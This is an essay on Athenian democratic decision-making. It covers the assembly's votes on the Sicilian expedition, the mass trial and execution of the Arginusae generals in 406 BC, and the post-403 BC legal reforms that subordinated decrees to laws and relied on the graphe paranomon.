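By the winter of 414 BC the siege of Syracuse was failing. Lamachus was dead, and a Spartan general, Gylippus, had arrived with troops and stopped the Athenians from walling the city in. Nicias sent the assembly a letter because he feared messengers would soften the news to please the crowd. He wrote that the besiegers were now under siege themselves. The ships were rotting, the slaves and foreign rowers were deserting, and he had kidney disease. He told the Athenians to recall the expedition or send another as large, and in either case to replace him.

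The assembly kept Nicias in command and voted for the second fleet. This decision is harder to defend than the original one, because the citizens now knew that Segesta had no money and that Sicily was uniting against them, and their commander had offered them the option of withdrawing.

The vote is also evidence that the expedition was not impulsive. The Athenians supported the war in the spring of 415 BC, stood by it on the fifth day and enlarged it more than a year and a half later, so if anything they were too slow to change their minds.

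The reinforcements arrived in 413 BC under Demosthenes, an experienced general, and Eurymedon. Demosthenes attacked the heights above Syracuse by night and failed, with heavy losses. He then argued for leaving while the fleet could still get out, but Nicias refused. Nicias said that the Athenians would never forgive a retreat they had not voted for, and that they would judge the generals by what the first clever speaker told them. He expected the soldiers who were now complaining to say at home that their commanders had taken bribes, and he said he preferred to die at the hands of the enemy.

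Nicias had other reasons to stay, including reports from friends inside Syracuse that the city was running out of money. But his fear of the voters was reasonable. In 424 BC the Athenians had exiled two generals and fined a third for coming home from Sicily without conquering it. They punished generals harshly to make them answer to the people, but the threat of punishment gave Nicias a reason to keep his army in a hopeless position.

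Nicias eventually gave way. Just as the army was about to sail, there was a lunar eclipse. Most of the soldiers wanted to wait, and the soothsayers prescribed a delay of 27 days, which Nicias accepted. The Syracusans used the time to defeat the fleet and block the harbour. About 40,000 men, by Thucydides's count, then set out overland without enough food. The rear division, some 6,000 men in all, surrendered after a day of attacks. Nicias's division broke at a river, where the enemy killed his men as they drank.

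The Syracusans executed Nicias and Demosthenes and put at least 7,000 prisoners in stone quarries, where each man got half a pint of water and a pint of grain a day. After about seventy days they sold most of the prisoners but kept the Athenians and the Greeks from Sicily and Italy who had fought with them. Athens and its allies had sent more than 200 warships to Sicily and lost nearly all of them, and few of the men came home.

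### Voters who disowned their vote

At first the Athenians did not believe the survivors. When they did, they turned on the speakers who had promoted the expedition, "as though they had not voted for it themselves", Thucydides writes. They were also furious with the soothsayers who had promised that they would conquer Sicily. Diodotus had complained in the Mytilene debate that the Athenians blamed speakers for decisions they had voted for themselves.

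The citizens had some cause for complaint, since their own envoys had brought back a false report. But Nicias had warned them in open assembly about the money, the cavalry, the distance and the Spartans, so they could not fairly claim ignorance of the risks.

Once the first shock passed, the Athenians found timber and money for new ships, cut spending and appointed a board of older men to advise them. Thucydides remarks that a frightened democracy is ready to be prudent. Two years later oligarchs overthrew the democracy for a time.

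### Where the fault lay

Thucydides offers explanations of the disaster that are hard to reconcile. He introduces the expedition by saying that most Athenians did not know how large Sicily was or how many people lived there, and did not realise that they were taking on a war almost as big as the one against Sparta. If their ignorance explains the disaster, the mistake was the original vote, and better information might have prevented it.

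Thucydides probably exaggerated the Athenians' ignorance of Sicily. Athens had sent twenty triremes there in 427 BC and forty more soon afterwards, and some of its forces stayed until 424 BC. Thousands of men had served there, and some of them must have been in the assembly. The citizens also heard Nicias list the strengths of the Sicilian cities before the final vote, and they responded by enlarging the fleet. They may still have misjudged Sicilian politics, about which Alcibiades was confident but badly mistaken. The Syracusans, who also had a democracy, judged Athens no better. When they heard that a fleet was coming, many of them laughed, and a popular leader named Athenagoras argued that the Athenians were too sensible to start a second war before finishing the first.

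Elsewhere, Thucydides blames the expedition's failure less on the assembly's misjudgement of the enemy than on the leaders at home, who neglected the troops they had sent and fought one another for popularity. He contrasts them with Pericles, who had led the people instead of following them. On this account, a crowd can choose a reasonable policy and still ruin it, because its leaders gain more from attacking their rivals than from making the policy work. The voters bear some blame too, since Pericles had advised them not to extend the empire during the war.

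Westlake (1958), in *Thucydides 2. 65. 11*, complains that this passage is unclear and gives no evidence. He finds one point in it markedly inconsistent with the full narrative of the campaign, and concludes that Thucydides wrote the narrative within a few years of the defeat and the passage only after the whole war had ended. The charge of feuding fits the recall of Alcibiades well. The charge of neglect is weaker, because the Athenians answered Nicias's letter with money and a second fleet. Westlake thinks only one order from home deserves criticism, the instruction to Demosthenes to raid the Spartan coast on his way to Sicily.

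The generals also made serious mistakes. On arrival, Lamachus wanted to attack Syracuse at once, while its people were unprepared. Nicias proposed to settle Segesta's quarrel, show off the fleet and go home, and Alcibiades wanted to collect allies first. They adopted Alcibiades's plan, but Athens soon recalled him. The Athenians then spent the winter away from Syracuse, and Demosthenes later believed that this delay had given Gylippus time to come. The assembly was still partly to blame, because it had chosen a commander who opposed the war and then refused to let him resign.

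Drokalos (2022), in *The Sicilian Expedition Reconsidered*, goes furthest in defending the vote. He uses neorealism, which explains states' actions by the balance of power between them. He points out that Athens had allied with Segesta in 458 BC, founded a colony in southern Italy in the 440s and made further alliances in the region before the war with Sparta began. In his view Alcibiades merely led a movement older than himself, and the ancient biographer Plutarch names Demostratus as the most active campaigner for the war. Drokalos argues that the expedition had a real chance of success and failed because of tactical errors, bad luck and Alcibiades's defection.

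This is good evidence that the Athenians did not act on a whim, but weaker evidence that they chose well, because people can want something unwise for decades. As Drokalos acknowledges, Plutarch also says that Pericles had held back the Athenians who wanted to conquer Sicily. Drokalos compares the expedition with the Roman general Scipio's invasion of Africa, a gamble that people admire because it worked. He is right that a bad result does not prove a bad decision, but a few successful gambles do not show that this one was worth the risk.

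Hindsight is a particular danger here because Thucydides tells the story so well. Rood (2017) notes that his account of the final stages of the Athenian defeat has been among the most admired parts of his work since antiquity, and considers whether the Athenians could have avoided the defeat. They had at least two clear chances, when Nicias offered them the option of withdrawal in his letter and when Demosthenes wanted to sail away.

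Drokalos also denies that Sicily was the main cause of Athens's final defeat. Athens fought on for nine years, remained the strongest power in the Aegean for much of that time and destroyed a Spartan fleet in 406 BC. Thucydides marvels at how long the city held out, and says that it gave in only after its citizens had turned on one another. But the expedition did damage beyond the loss of the fleets. The Spartans were readier to invade because Athens was fighting two wars at once, and in 413 BC they built the fort at Decelea. More than 20,000 slaves escaped, and the Athenians lost the use of their farmland and had to import everything they needed.

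## The trial of the Arginusae generals in 406 BC

In 406 BC an Athenian fleet beat the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, just east of Lesbos. The Athenians then executed six of the generals who had won the battle, and regretted it only after the men were dead. In the case of Mytilene, they had changed their minds early enough for a second ship to stop the killing.

The fullest account comes from Xenophon's *Hellenica*, which continues the history of the war from where Thucydides stops. Kapellos (2019), in *Xenophon and Lysias on the Arginousai Trial*, notes that Xenophon was living in Athens at the time and could have talked to people who took part. But Xenophon was unsympathetic to democracy and plainly thought the generals innocent. Diodorus, a Sicilian Greek who wrote in the first century BC, is kinder to Theramenes, the politician whom Xenophon blames most. Kapellos trusts Xenophon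 more because Xenophon was a contemporary and Diodorus probably took his favourable view of Theramenes from Ephorus, an earlier historian whom Kapellos considers unreliable on the subject.

### The victory and the storm

A Spartan fleet had trapped the Athenian general Conon at Mytilene, and Athens and its allies sent ships to rescue him. Xenophon and Diodorus both put the relief fleet at 150 ships, according to History of War's *Battle of Arginusae, 406 BC*. Eight generals commanded it. The Spartan commander, Callicratidas, fell overboard and disappeared, and his side lost about seventy ships. The Athenians lost 25, along with nearly everyone aboard. Great Books Guy's *On the Arginousai Affair in Xenophon and Diodorus Sicilus* (2021) gives the number of men left in the water as about 5,000. That is probably too high, because it is about the full crews of 25 triremes and some of the men must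 have died in the fighting.

The generals went ashore and discussed what to do. Diomedon wanted the whole fleet to pick up survivors, while Erasinides wanted it to sail at once against the Spartan ships still blockading Mytilene. Thrasyllus proposed doing both. The generals accepted his plan and assigned 47 ships to the rescue under several captains, among them Theramenes and Thrasybulus, both former generals. A storm then kept both groups from setting out.

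The generals first planned to write home that they had assigned the rescue to Theramenes and Thrasybulus. Diomedon and Pericles, the son of the famous statesman, persuaded their colleagues to leave this out, and the letter that reached Athens blamed only the weather.

### The hearing that ended at dusk

The Athenians dismissed all eight generals who had fought in the battle. Two of them, Protomachus and Aristogenes, stayed away from Athens, and the other six went home. Archedemus, a popular leader who ran a fund for poor relief, accused Erasinides of keeping public money and of misconduct as general, and a court jailed him. The others described the battle and the storm to the council. Timocrates proposed jailing them too and sending their case to the assembly, and the council did so.

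Theramenes led the attack in the assembly. He cited the generals' letter as proof that they had blamed nobody else for the failed rescue. The generals answered that they had assigned the rescue to Theramenes, Thrasybulus and other competent men, but they refused to accuse them and said that the storm had made rescue impossible. They had to be brief because the assembly did not give them the time the law prescribed. Harris, cited by Kapellos, estimates that defendants in a public trial may normally have had up to three hours each.

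The generals still came close to persuading the assembly. Their pilots and many shipmates supported their story, and several citizens offered to post bail. By then it was too dark to see raised hands, so the assembly postponed the matter to another meeting and told the council to propose how to try the men. Xenophon's account leaves little doubt that the assembly favored the generals, though a vote that evening would probably have released them on bail, not acquitted them.

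### The festival

Before the assembly met again, the Athenians celebrated the Apaturia, a festival at which fathers and kinsmen gathered, and many families had someone missing that year. Xenophon claims that Theramenes and his supporters got a large number of people to wear mourning clothes, crop their hair and come to the next meeting pretending to be relatives of the dead. He adds they bribed a councillor named Callixeinus to accuse the generals in the council.

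In Diodorus the mourners are real relatives demanding revenge, which Essayist Lawyer (2015) finds more plausible than Xenophon's claim that they were impostors. Kapellos defends Xenophon, arguing that Athens was too large for citizens to recognise everyone and that impostors could have mixed with the truly bereaved. That is possible, but the loss of 25 crews had left so many real mourners that Theramenes hardly needed impostors.

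Whichever version is right, the adjournment made the citizens angrier. At dusk they had been leaning towards the generals, but at the next meeting most of them wanted a quick verdict, although Xenophon mentions no new evidence about the storm except one survivor's story. The interval had given families time to grieve together and the accusers time to prepare. It may also have changed the audience, since bereaved men now had a strong reason to attend. Delay alone could not be expected to calm the voters, and the assembly had adjourned only because it was getting dark.

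### One vote for all the generals

The council brought in a motion that Callixeinus had drafted. It stated that the Athenians had already heard both sides and should now vote, tribe by tribe, on all the generals together. Each tribe would have two urns, the first for guilty votes and the second for not guilty, so neighbours could presumably see which one a man used. The penalty was death and the confiscation of the generals' property, with a tenth going to Athena. The motion described the lost sailors as the men who had won the battle, and Kapellos observes that this wording credited the victory to the crews rather than their commanders.

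A man then told the assembly that he had survived by floating on a meal tub. He said the drowning men had asked him to report that the generals had abandoned the bravest defenders of their country.

Euryptolemus, a kinsman of Pericles, and others served Callixeinus with a summons for making an unlawful proposal, which should have halted the motion. As Xenophon tells it, some citizens applauded, but most shouted that it was monstrous to prevent the people from doing whatever they wished. A man named Lyciscus then proposed to judge Euryptolemus and the others by the same vote as the generals unless they withdrew the summons. The crowd roared approval, and they withdrew the summons.

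Some members of the presiding committee still refused to put the motion to a vote because they considered it illegal. Callixeinus returned to the platform and threatened them with the same charge, and the crowd shouted for them to be summoned too. They all gave way except the philosopher Socrates, who said he would do nothing against the law.

In the *Hellenica*, Xenophon describes Socrates only as a member of the committee, but in the *Memorabilia*, his recollections of the philosopher, he makes him its chairman that day. The difference affects how much Socrates could have obstructed. Carawan, in *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*, cites the *Axiochus*, a dialogue wrongly attributed to Plato, which suggests that the final vote took place a day later, apparently so that more cooperative officials could preside. If Socrates was chairman, his opponents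 could have waited for his one-day term to end. The *Hellenica* describes no such pause, and the meeting continues without his consent.

Athens therefore had at least two ways to stop the motion, and people tried both. The law did not protect those who tried, and they had to openly defy an angry crowd that could condemn them along with the generals.

### Euryptolemus and the two votes

Euryptolemus had given up his prosecution, but he still spoke to the assembly. Xenophon composed the version of the speech that we have, so it is not a transcript. In it Euryptolemus proposed separate trials rather than asking for mercy. The assembly could use the decree of Cannonus, which required anyone accused of wronging the people to plead in chains and, if convicted, to be put to death in a pit. Or it could use the law against traitors and temple robbers, which provided for trial in a court and denied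 the guilty a grave in Attica. He suggested dividing the day of each trial into three parts, for the accusers, the defence and the vote, and invited the citizens to begin with his own relative.

A general found guilty would have died under either proposal. Euryptolemus was asking for perhaps six more days so that each of the six generals could receive a separate verdict. He said that the Athenians had allowed a full day's defence to Aristarchus, who had helped overthrow the democracy in 411 BC and later betrayed a border fort to Thebes. He asked why they were in such a hurry, since they would keep the power to kill or acquit anyone they pleased if they followed the law. He warned them that they might kill an innocent man, and that repentance would then be painful and useless.

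The assembly at first chose his proposal over the council's. Then Menecles objected under oath, and the citizens voted again and chose the council's motion. Xenophon writes that they condemned all eight generals and executed the six who were in Athens. Diodorus adds a scene that *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* retells. On the way to his death, Diomedon reminded the people to fulfil the vows the generals had made before the battle, since they could no longer do it themselves.

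Xenophon doesn't explain what Menecles objected to. Hansen takes the objection as a challenge to the legality of Euryptolemus's proposal, but in that case the proposal should have waited for a court, and the assembly would have had no reason to vote again immediately. Carawan thinks the Greek more naturally describes a demand for a recount.

If Carawan is right, the reversal is weaker evidence of fickleness than it looks. The officials judged the vote by eye, so if it was close, they could have reached a different result the second time even if hardly anyone had changed his mind. They had also just heard the crowd threaten to prosecute them, though Xenophon does not accuse them of misreporting the vote. Kapellos reads the passage as proof that the people were fickle and does not consider whether the officials could have caused the reversal.

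### Was the trial illegal?

It is hard to identify the law the Athenians broke. Carawan points out that they had no constitutional document guaranteeing due process and no general statute promising every citizen a jury, and that the assembly did debate the case at length. A few scholars deny that the assembly broke any law. Kapellos relies on evidence collected by Harris for a rule that nobody should be put to death without a proper trial. A few minutes to speak at an earlier meeting would not have satisfied that rule.

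By 399 BC the Athenians seem to have accepted that trying the generals together was unlawful. In Plato's version of his defence speech that year, Socrates tells the jurors that they had all later come to this view. Kapellos takes this to mean that the assembly passed a formal decree, but the phrase could equally describe public opinion. Either way, Socrates, or Plato on his behalf, is unlikely to have invented a change of mind that so many Athenians could have denied.

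### Regret, and the hunt for deceivers

Xenophon says only that the Athenians repented "not long afterwards". Kapellos estimates the gap at about a year, and finds second thoughts about the trial in the *Frogs*, a comedy by Aristophanes from 405 BC. The assembly voted to bring complaints against those who had deceived the people. Such a complaint, called a *probole*, let the citizens give a preliminary verdict before a court heard the case.

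Callixeinus and four others had to provide guarantors, who kept them in custody. The four were probably Archedemus, Timocrates, Lyciscus and Menecles, the other men who had acted against the generals. All five escaped before trial during factional fighting. Callixeinus came back when the democrats returned to power in 403 BC, and an amnesty protected him from prosecution. But according to Xenophon, everyone hated him, and he starved to death.

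Diodorus, quoted in The Historian's Hut's *The Political and Criminal Descent of Callixenus* (2020), tells a different story. If he is right, the Athenians regretted condemning the generals without a proper hearing, but then refused to let Callixeinus, who had proposed the condemnation, speak in his own defence. They chained him and threw him into the public prison, but he dug his way out and fled to the enemy at Decelea.

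The Athenians' claim that Callixeinus had deceived them is only partly convincing. The mourners may have been fakes and the man on the meal tub may have lied. But before the vote, Euryptolemus had told the citizens about the storm, the 47 ships and the orders to Theramenes, and had predicted that they would regret condemning the generals. They had also turned on the speakers who urged the Sicilian expedition after it failed. Carawan suggests a better ground for prosecuting Callixeinus, that he had helped to crush a lawful challenge with threats. Punishing him for this might have deterred others.

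Theramenes was not among the accused. Kapellos's explanation is that Theramenes is absent from the record after the first hearing, so he had no formal responsibility for the motion that led to the generals' execution.

The verdict comes close to an impulsive decision in the strict sense, because the Athenians had heard the main facts before they voted and later rejected what they had decided. It is uncertain how much they learned in the months between the vote and that reversal.

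### Anger, faction and guilt

Older historians usually described the trial as mob rule. Ellopos' *History of Ancient Greece*, a nineteenth-century account by William Smith, says "clamour and violence" overpowered the officials. Gish, a modern scholar, considers this view a prejudice against direct democracy. He argues that the citizens voted at least seven times over several days, that shouting was a normal way to approve or disapprove, and that they were defending popular rule only five years after an oligarchic coup.

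Sano, in *O povo arrependido*, accepts that the Athenians followed a complicated procedure and were not simply out of control, but doubts that they were defending democracy. Diomedon and Thrasyllus had both taken part in the democratic resistance to the coup, which makes them odd targets, and Theramenes later joined an oligarchy. Sano also points out that by presenting the decision as deliberate, Gish's defence makes the Athenians look worse than if they had acted in anger. The number of votes is a poor measure of how carefully the citizens thought, since at the crucial moment most of them shouted down an attempt to let a court examine the motion.

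A political feud could explain how the accusations began. According to research by Nemeth that Carawan summarises, five of the condemned generals had ties to Alcibiades, whose associates were gaining influence while Theramenes was losing it. Theramenes also had reason to fear being punished for the failed rescue, since he had been in charge of it. In Diodorus, the generals accuse him and he defends himself, and the historian Andrewes accepted that they had started the quarrel. Kapellos rejects this and prefers Xenophon's account, in which the generals refuse to blame anyone.

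Two years later, Theramenes' fellow oligarch Critias accused him of having destroyed the generals to save himself, and Theramenes replied that they had accused him first. Both men were fighting for power at the time, and Theramenes was also fighting for his life, so neither is a reliable witness. Theramenes may not have wanted the generals dead, since Athens had apparently never executed a general before. His self-interest also does not explain why Thrasybulus, who had the same assignment, took no recorded part in the prosecution, or why so many other citizens supported it.

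Sano's own reading starts from the Athenians' anger. Xenophon never uses the word "anger" in his account of the trial, but in the *Memorabilia* he says that the people were angry with Socrates for refusing to hold the vote. Greeks regarded remorse as a typical result of acting in anger, and in Plato's *Laws* a man who kills in sudden rage and regrets it gets a lighter penalty than one who plans his revenge. By showing the people as first enraged and then sorry, Xenophon may have been excusing them a little. But Sano is interpreting Xenophon's portrait of the Athenians, which cannot establish what they felt.

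Some of the generals may also have deserved punishment. The speechwriter Lysias (not the general of that name) seems to say so in his prosecution of Eratosthenes in 403/402 BC. Eratosthenes had been one of the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled Athens after the war. In the translation in the online Perseus library, Lysias tells the jurors that they had put victorious commanders to death to satisfy the valour of the men lost at sea, and that it would be monstrous to spare the Thirty. Gish takes this as approval of the verdict. Kapellos shows that the passage is poor evidence, because Lysias wanted a severe sentence and had reason to flatter the jurors by treating an earlier severe sentence as just. Lysias left out the illegality of the generals' trial, which would have spoiled the comparison.

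The speech for the defence gives better grounds for suspicion. Euryptolemus concedes that the generals landed and debated while men were still in the water, and that they planned to send most of the fleet elsewhere. The French historian Cloché conjectured that they delayed until rescue was no longer possible. Euryptolemus also says that the Athenians lost only twelve ships, fewer than half the number in Xenophon's own narrative, perhaps to make 47 rescue ships seem more than enough.

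The generals were not equally responsible. Diomedon had wanted every ship to look for survivors. Another general, whom Diodorus identifies as Lysias, had himself been shipwrecked and survived by luck. The Athenians condemned both by the same vote as Erasinides, who had wanted to leave at once for Mytilene. Even if some of the generals were guilty, the assembly could not convict them in a single vote without also convicting the rest.

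### The defeat at Aegospotami

In 405 BC the Spartan admiral Lysander defeated the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami, in the Hellespont. Athens lost control of the sea and could no longer import food. The city went hungry and eventually surrendered, as Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* recounts. History of War suggests that the executions may have contributed to Athens' defeat by depriving it of experienced commanders.

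The executions probably did some harm to the Athenian war effort, but the harm is easy to exaggerate. The Athenians had dismissed all eight generals before the trial, so even if acquitted, none could have returned to command without a new election. Conon kept his post, and the assembly gave him two new colleagues, Adeimantus and Philocles. The Spartans had also changed commanders. Xenophon records that Sparta's allies and the Persian prince Cyrus asked for Lysander to return. Many Athenians suspected that treachery, rather than the executions, caused their later defeat at sea, and Lysias accused the Thirty of having worked for that defeat. Blaming the executions for the loss of the war means assuming that the Athenians would have re-elected at least one of the dead men, and that he would have outfought Lysander or kept the fleet away from him.

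## How Athens restrained its assembly after 403 BC

Athens lost both the Peloponnesian War and its democracy as a result of its defeat at Aegospotami. In 404 BC an oligarchy replaced the democracy for the second time in seven years, and the assembly had voted for the change both times. When democrats regained power in 403 BC, they kept the assembly but moved lawmaking out of it, and they came to rely on the courts to check its decrees.

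### Two votes against democracy

In 411 BC, with the fleet lost in Sicily and money running out, the politician Pisander told the Athenians that Persia would pay for the war if they recalled Alcibiades and accepted a less democratic government. By the time of the decisive vote, Thucydides writes, the conspirators had murdered several opponents and the rest were afraid to speak. The assembly met at Colonus, about two kilometres outside the city. It first allowed any citizen to propose whatever he liked and set heavy penalties for prosecuting him for an unlawful proposal. It then gave full powers to a council of 400 men, and nobody spoke against the motion.

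The Four Hundred lasted about four months. The vote followed so many murders that it is poor evidence that most citizens wanted an oligarchy. But it showed that the assembly could suspend the existing safeguard by an ordinary vote just when the city needed it.

The vote of 404 BC was hardly free either, because the Spartan admiral Lysander was there when the Athenians appointed thirty men to draw up new laws. The Thirty ruled as they pleased and, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, killed at least 1,500 people before exiled democrats defeated them.

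Carawan points out that the Four Hundred and the Thirty both began as committees to reform the constitution. He also sees the board of older men appointed after the Sicilian disaster as a first step towards the Four Hundred. The Athenians had twice put a few trusted men in charge of the many, and both times it ended badly. After 403 BC they used large panels of ordinary citizens instead.

### Laws above decrees

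In the fifth century, as Hansen shows, the Athenians could call any decision of the assembly either a law (*nomos*) or a decree (*psephisma*). When they revised their laws between 403 and 399 BC, they separated the two. A law was now a permanent rule that applied to everyone, and a decree dealt with a particular person or situation, usually for a limited time. No decree of the council or the assembly could have more authority than a law.

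Canevaro explains in *Athenian Constitutionalism* that an Athenian decree had to respect every law in force, including those on taxes, inheritance and the running of a single sanctuary. Modern constitutions, by contrast, usually protect only a short list of basic rules.

The assembly still decided on war and peace by decree, and the new lawmaking procedure did not cover decrees. It would not have applied to the orders to kill the Mytilenians or to invade Sicily, since both would have been decrees. The reforms did more to prevent another trial like that of the Arginusae generals, because the courts now heard most trials, although the assembly kept some political ones until about 355 BC.

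### How a new law passed

Passing a new law now took at least a month and required the approval of several bodies. On Canevaro's reconstruction, the council first put lawmaking on the assembly's agenda. The assembly then voted on whether to accept proposals for new laws, so citizens had to agree that there was a problem before anyone offered a solution. If the assembly agreed, volunteers published their drafts for a month. After that, the assembly set a date for the lawmakers (*nomothetai*) to meet and elected advocates to defend any existing laws that the drafts contradicted.

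The proposer had to argue against the advocates in court and get those older laws repealed before the *nomothetai* voted on his draft. Even after it passed, any citizen could prosecute him for enacting an unsuitable law if he had skipped a step or left a contradictory law in force. Citizens could also challenge an old law at an annual review, where a jury chose between it and a replacement.

Historians disagree about parts of the lawmaking procedure. Hansen (1985) concludes in *Athenian "Nomothesia"* that the *nomothetai* always came from the 6,000 citizens selected as jurors for the year, and that they voted by show of hands. He has since challenged Canevaro's version, and Canevaro has defended it. On either account, a speaker could no longer change a standing law by persuading a single meeting of the assembly. A law aimed at a named individual also needed permission from an assembly of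 at least 6,000, voting by ballot.

These rules blocked the method that the conspirators of 411 BC had used. The right to prosecute unlawful proposals rested on law, so a decree could no longer suspend it. An assembly that was frightened enough might still have ignored the rule, as the crowd at the generals' trial had ignored the prosecution of Callixeinus.

### The prosecution for an unlawful proposal

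The main restraint on decrees was the *graphe paranomon*, the suit that Euryptolemus had tried to bring in 406 BC. Athens had no public prosecutor, so any citizen could bring the suit. He swore an oath to prosecute, which suspended the decree, and he could do this either before the assembly voted on the motion or after it had passed. His written indictment had to name the laws that the decree broke, and at the trial a board displayed the decree beside those laws.

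At least 501 jurors heard the case. Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren (2018) note in *Making direct democracy work* that a court often spent a whole day on one case, while the assembly dealt with several matters in half a day. Jurors had to be at least thirty, which excluded about a third of citizens.

Losing the case could ruin the proposer. Some juries imposed fines so heavy that he owed the state money for the rest of his life, though one man paid only 25 drachmas. A proposer convicted three times lost his political rights.

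A prosecutor also risked a fine of 1,000 drachmas, at least 400 days' wages, if he dropped the case or won less than a fifth of the votes. Lyttkens and colleagues write that a prosecutor who fell short of a fifth could never bring this kind of suit again. Harris (2019) argues in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases* that he lost the right to bring public cases of any kind. These penalties discouraged frivolous suits, but they must also have deterred some citizens who had a good case but few friends.

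Most handbooks add that the proposer was safe from punishment after a year, although a court could annul his decree at any time. Carawan doubts this because the clear evidence for the one-year limit concerns suits against laws, and he thinks an ancient editor wrongly extended it to decrees. He finds no probable early case in which a court overturned a decree that officials had already carried out. Many decrees, especially those that ordered a punishment, could not be reversed by that point. If he is right, the suit protected the city only when someone acted before the decree was carried out. An Athenian who objected to the first Mytilene decree, for example, would have had to swear his oath before the ship reached Lesbos.

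Suspension could defeat a proposal without a verdict. In the late 350s BC, a councillor named Aristocrates got the council to endorse special protection for Charidemus, a mercenary commander. Before the assembly could approve it, an opponent brought a suit. The council's proposals expired after a year, and this one had lapsed by the time the case reached a jury. Demosthenes, who wrote the prosecution's speech, still asked the jurors to punish Aristocrates.

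### Apollodorus and the festival fund

A dispute over war finance in 349/348 BC shows how the suit worked, from the motion to the fine. Athens was preparing to send troops to Euboea and to Olynthus, a northern city under attack by Philip II of Macedon, but was short of money. Apollodorus, a member of the council, proposed that the assembly decide whether the year's surplus should go to the army or to the fund that paid for citizens' festival tickets. The council agreed, and the citizens voted to give the money to the army. According to the surviving account, nobody raised his hand against it.

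Stephanus, an enemy of Apollodorus, then prosecuted him for making an unlawful proposal. Carawan explains that the legal objection was probably that Apollodorus had asked the assembly an open question about something the law had already settled. Stephanus also produced witnesses who said Apollodorus had owed money to the treasury for twenty-five years, which would have barred him from proposing anything.

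The jury convicted Apollodorus and annulled the decree. Stephanus asked for a penalty of fifteen talents, about five times what Apollodorus owned, but the jurors set it at one talent (6,000 drachmas).

This account comes from a speech by Apollodorus's brother-in-law in a later lawsuit against Stephanus's partner, so it is hardly impartial. He calls the witnesses liars and says everyone now agreed that Apollodorus had given good advice. The claim about the advice has some support, because the Athenians did transfer the festival money to the army in 339 BC. By then Olynthus had fallen, and Philip defeated Athens the following year. The suit had given the public time to reconsider, but in this case their first decision may well have been better.

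The same speech defends the decree on the ground that the people should have the power to do as they wish with their own property. The crowd had shouted much the same thing at Euryptolemus more than half a century earlier. Some Athenians evidently still thought a court should not overrule the assembly.

### What the suit was for

Hans Julius Wolff, a German legal historian, argued in 1970 that the Athenians invented the suit between 427 and 415 BC to protect their legal system from the assembly's blunders. In his view, prosecutors drew general principles from particular laws and judged new decrees by them. Euryptolemus did this crudely in 406 BC, and Demosthenes did it more skillfully fifty years later.

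Ulrich Kahrstedt objected in the 1930s that the suit could not have begun as a defence of higher law, because no law ranked above a decree before 403 BC. Carawan develops this point, arguing that the early suits punished men who had abused their official authority, and that *paranomon* then meant a breach of customary conduct more often than a conflict with a written law. In his view, the idea that a court should protect the laws from the people emerged after the Arginusae trial. Euryptolemus expressed it early and forcefully, and the reforms then made it normal.

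Carawan's best evidence is that when the crowd shouted Euryptolemus down, nobody in Xenophon's account replied that the suit existed to restrain the people. But Xenophon may have left such a reply out, and hardly any arguments survive from suits brought between about 400 BC and the 350s, when the change would have taken hold. The conspirators of 411 BC thought they had to disable the suit before proposing an oligarchy, which Carawan reads as a sign that Athenians saw it as an obstacle to reform rather than a safeguard. But a democrat would have seen an obstacle to a coup as a safeguard, whatever the suit's inventors intended.

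Historians disagree about whether fourth-century jurors cared about the law. Hansen regards the cases as mainly political trials. He believes the courts gradually came to treat a decree as unlawful merely because it was undesirable, which let them overturn almost anything the assembly did. Yunis argues that a prosecutor had to show both that a decree was illegal and that it was bad for the city. Canevaro puts more weight on legality, because jurors swore to judge the charge in the indictment and litigants swore to keep to the point. He admits that how the Athenians designed a procedure and how they used it are separate questions. The case of Apollodorus fits Hansen's and Yunis's views better, if his brother-in-law is right that Stephanus won with accusations unrelated to the indictment.

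Even where jurors applied the law, it gave little protection to outsiders. In an abstract posted by Legal History Blog (2010), the legal scholar Adriaan Lanni argues that prosecutors consistently presented challenged measures as threats to democratic lawmaking or the courts. The review therefore protected how the people made decisions but did not enforce moral limits on what they could decide. No known Athenian law forbade the assembly to kill the men of a captured city. Someone could have used the suit to delay such an order and argue, as Diodotus did, that it was unwise, but a jury that agreed with the assembly would have let it go ahead.

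### A check by the people on themselves

The jurors were ordinary citizens, with no legal training and no judge to direct them. Carugati, Calvert and Weingast (2023), in *Judicial Review by the People Themselves*, contrast this with modern systems in which expert judges restrain a majority. Cammack (2013), in *Rethinking Athenian Democracy*, argues that the courts, not the assembly, were the most distinctively democratic institution in Athens. Large panels of jurors chosen by lot made decisions that nobody could appeal. She takes seriously the view in the *Constitution of the Athenians* that democracy continued to grow after 403 BC. Most modern scholars have doubted this because they assume that limiting the assembly meant limiting the people.

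Cammack's view explains why the democrats who had just overthrown the Thirty would create these restraints. But jurors still differed from the assembly in that they were older, had volunteered for the year, and voted in secret after hearing both sides at length.

Lanni also wrote about the suit with Adrian Vermeule, another legal scholar. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens* (2013), they interpret many Athenian institutions as precautions that the Athenians accepted to guard against the worst political outcomes, even if this meant giving up some good ones. In an extract published in Equality by Lot (*Lanni and Vermeule*, 2012), they argue that choosing officials by lot, rotating them and making them serve in groups stopped any one man from gaining enough power to threaten the assembly. A reader replied that this leaves out the courts and the *nomothetai*, which used the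 lot and could overrule the assembly or legislate in its place. Lanni and Vermeule had already said that limiting officials was only one of several purposes of the lot, but the objection is fair for the period after 403 BC.

Lanni and Vermeule judge that selection by lot, rotation and shared office succeeded. They consider ostracism, a vote to exile one man for ten years, a failure that increased the danger of tyranny. They conclude that the *graphe paranomon* "collapsed into futility".

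### Suits, politicians and honours

Historians know of 35 prosecutions for unlawful proposals between 403 and 322 BC. Hansen thinks juries may have heard about one a month, which Lyttkens and colleagues calculate would make roughly 800 in all. The assembly passed perhaps 30,000 decrees in the same years, so about one in forty would have gone to court. That rate is high for a procedure said to have become futile, though much of the litigation concerned minor matters.

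| Subject | Known decrees | Known suits |
|---|---|---|
| Honours and grants of citizenship | 362 | 18 |
| War and foreign policy | 192 | 4 |
| Religion and festivals | 35 | 0 |
| Finance and public works | 17 | 5 |
| Other | 60 | 8 |
| Total | 666 | 35 |

These figures, which Lyttkens and colleagues take from Hansen, do not give reliable rates. Most of the decrees survive on stone, and a man who received an honour had good reason to have it inscribed. The suits are known almost entirely from literature, and the scribes who later copied the speeches may have preferred quarrels between famous men. Still, only four of the known suits concerned war and foreign policy, where the assembly could do the most damage.

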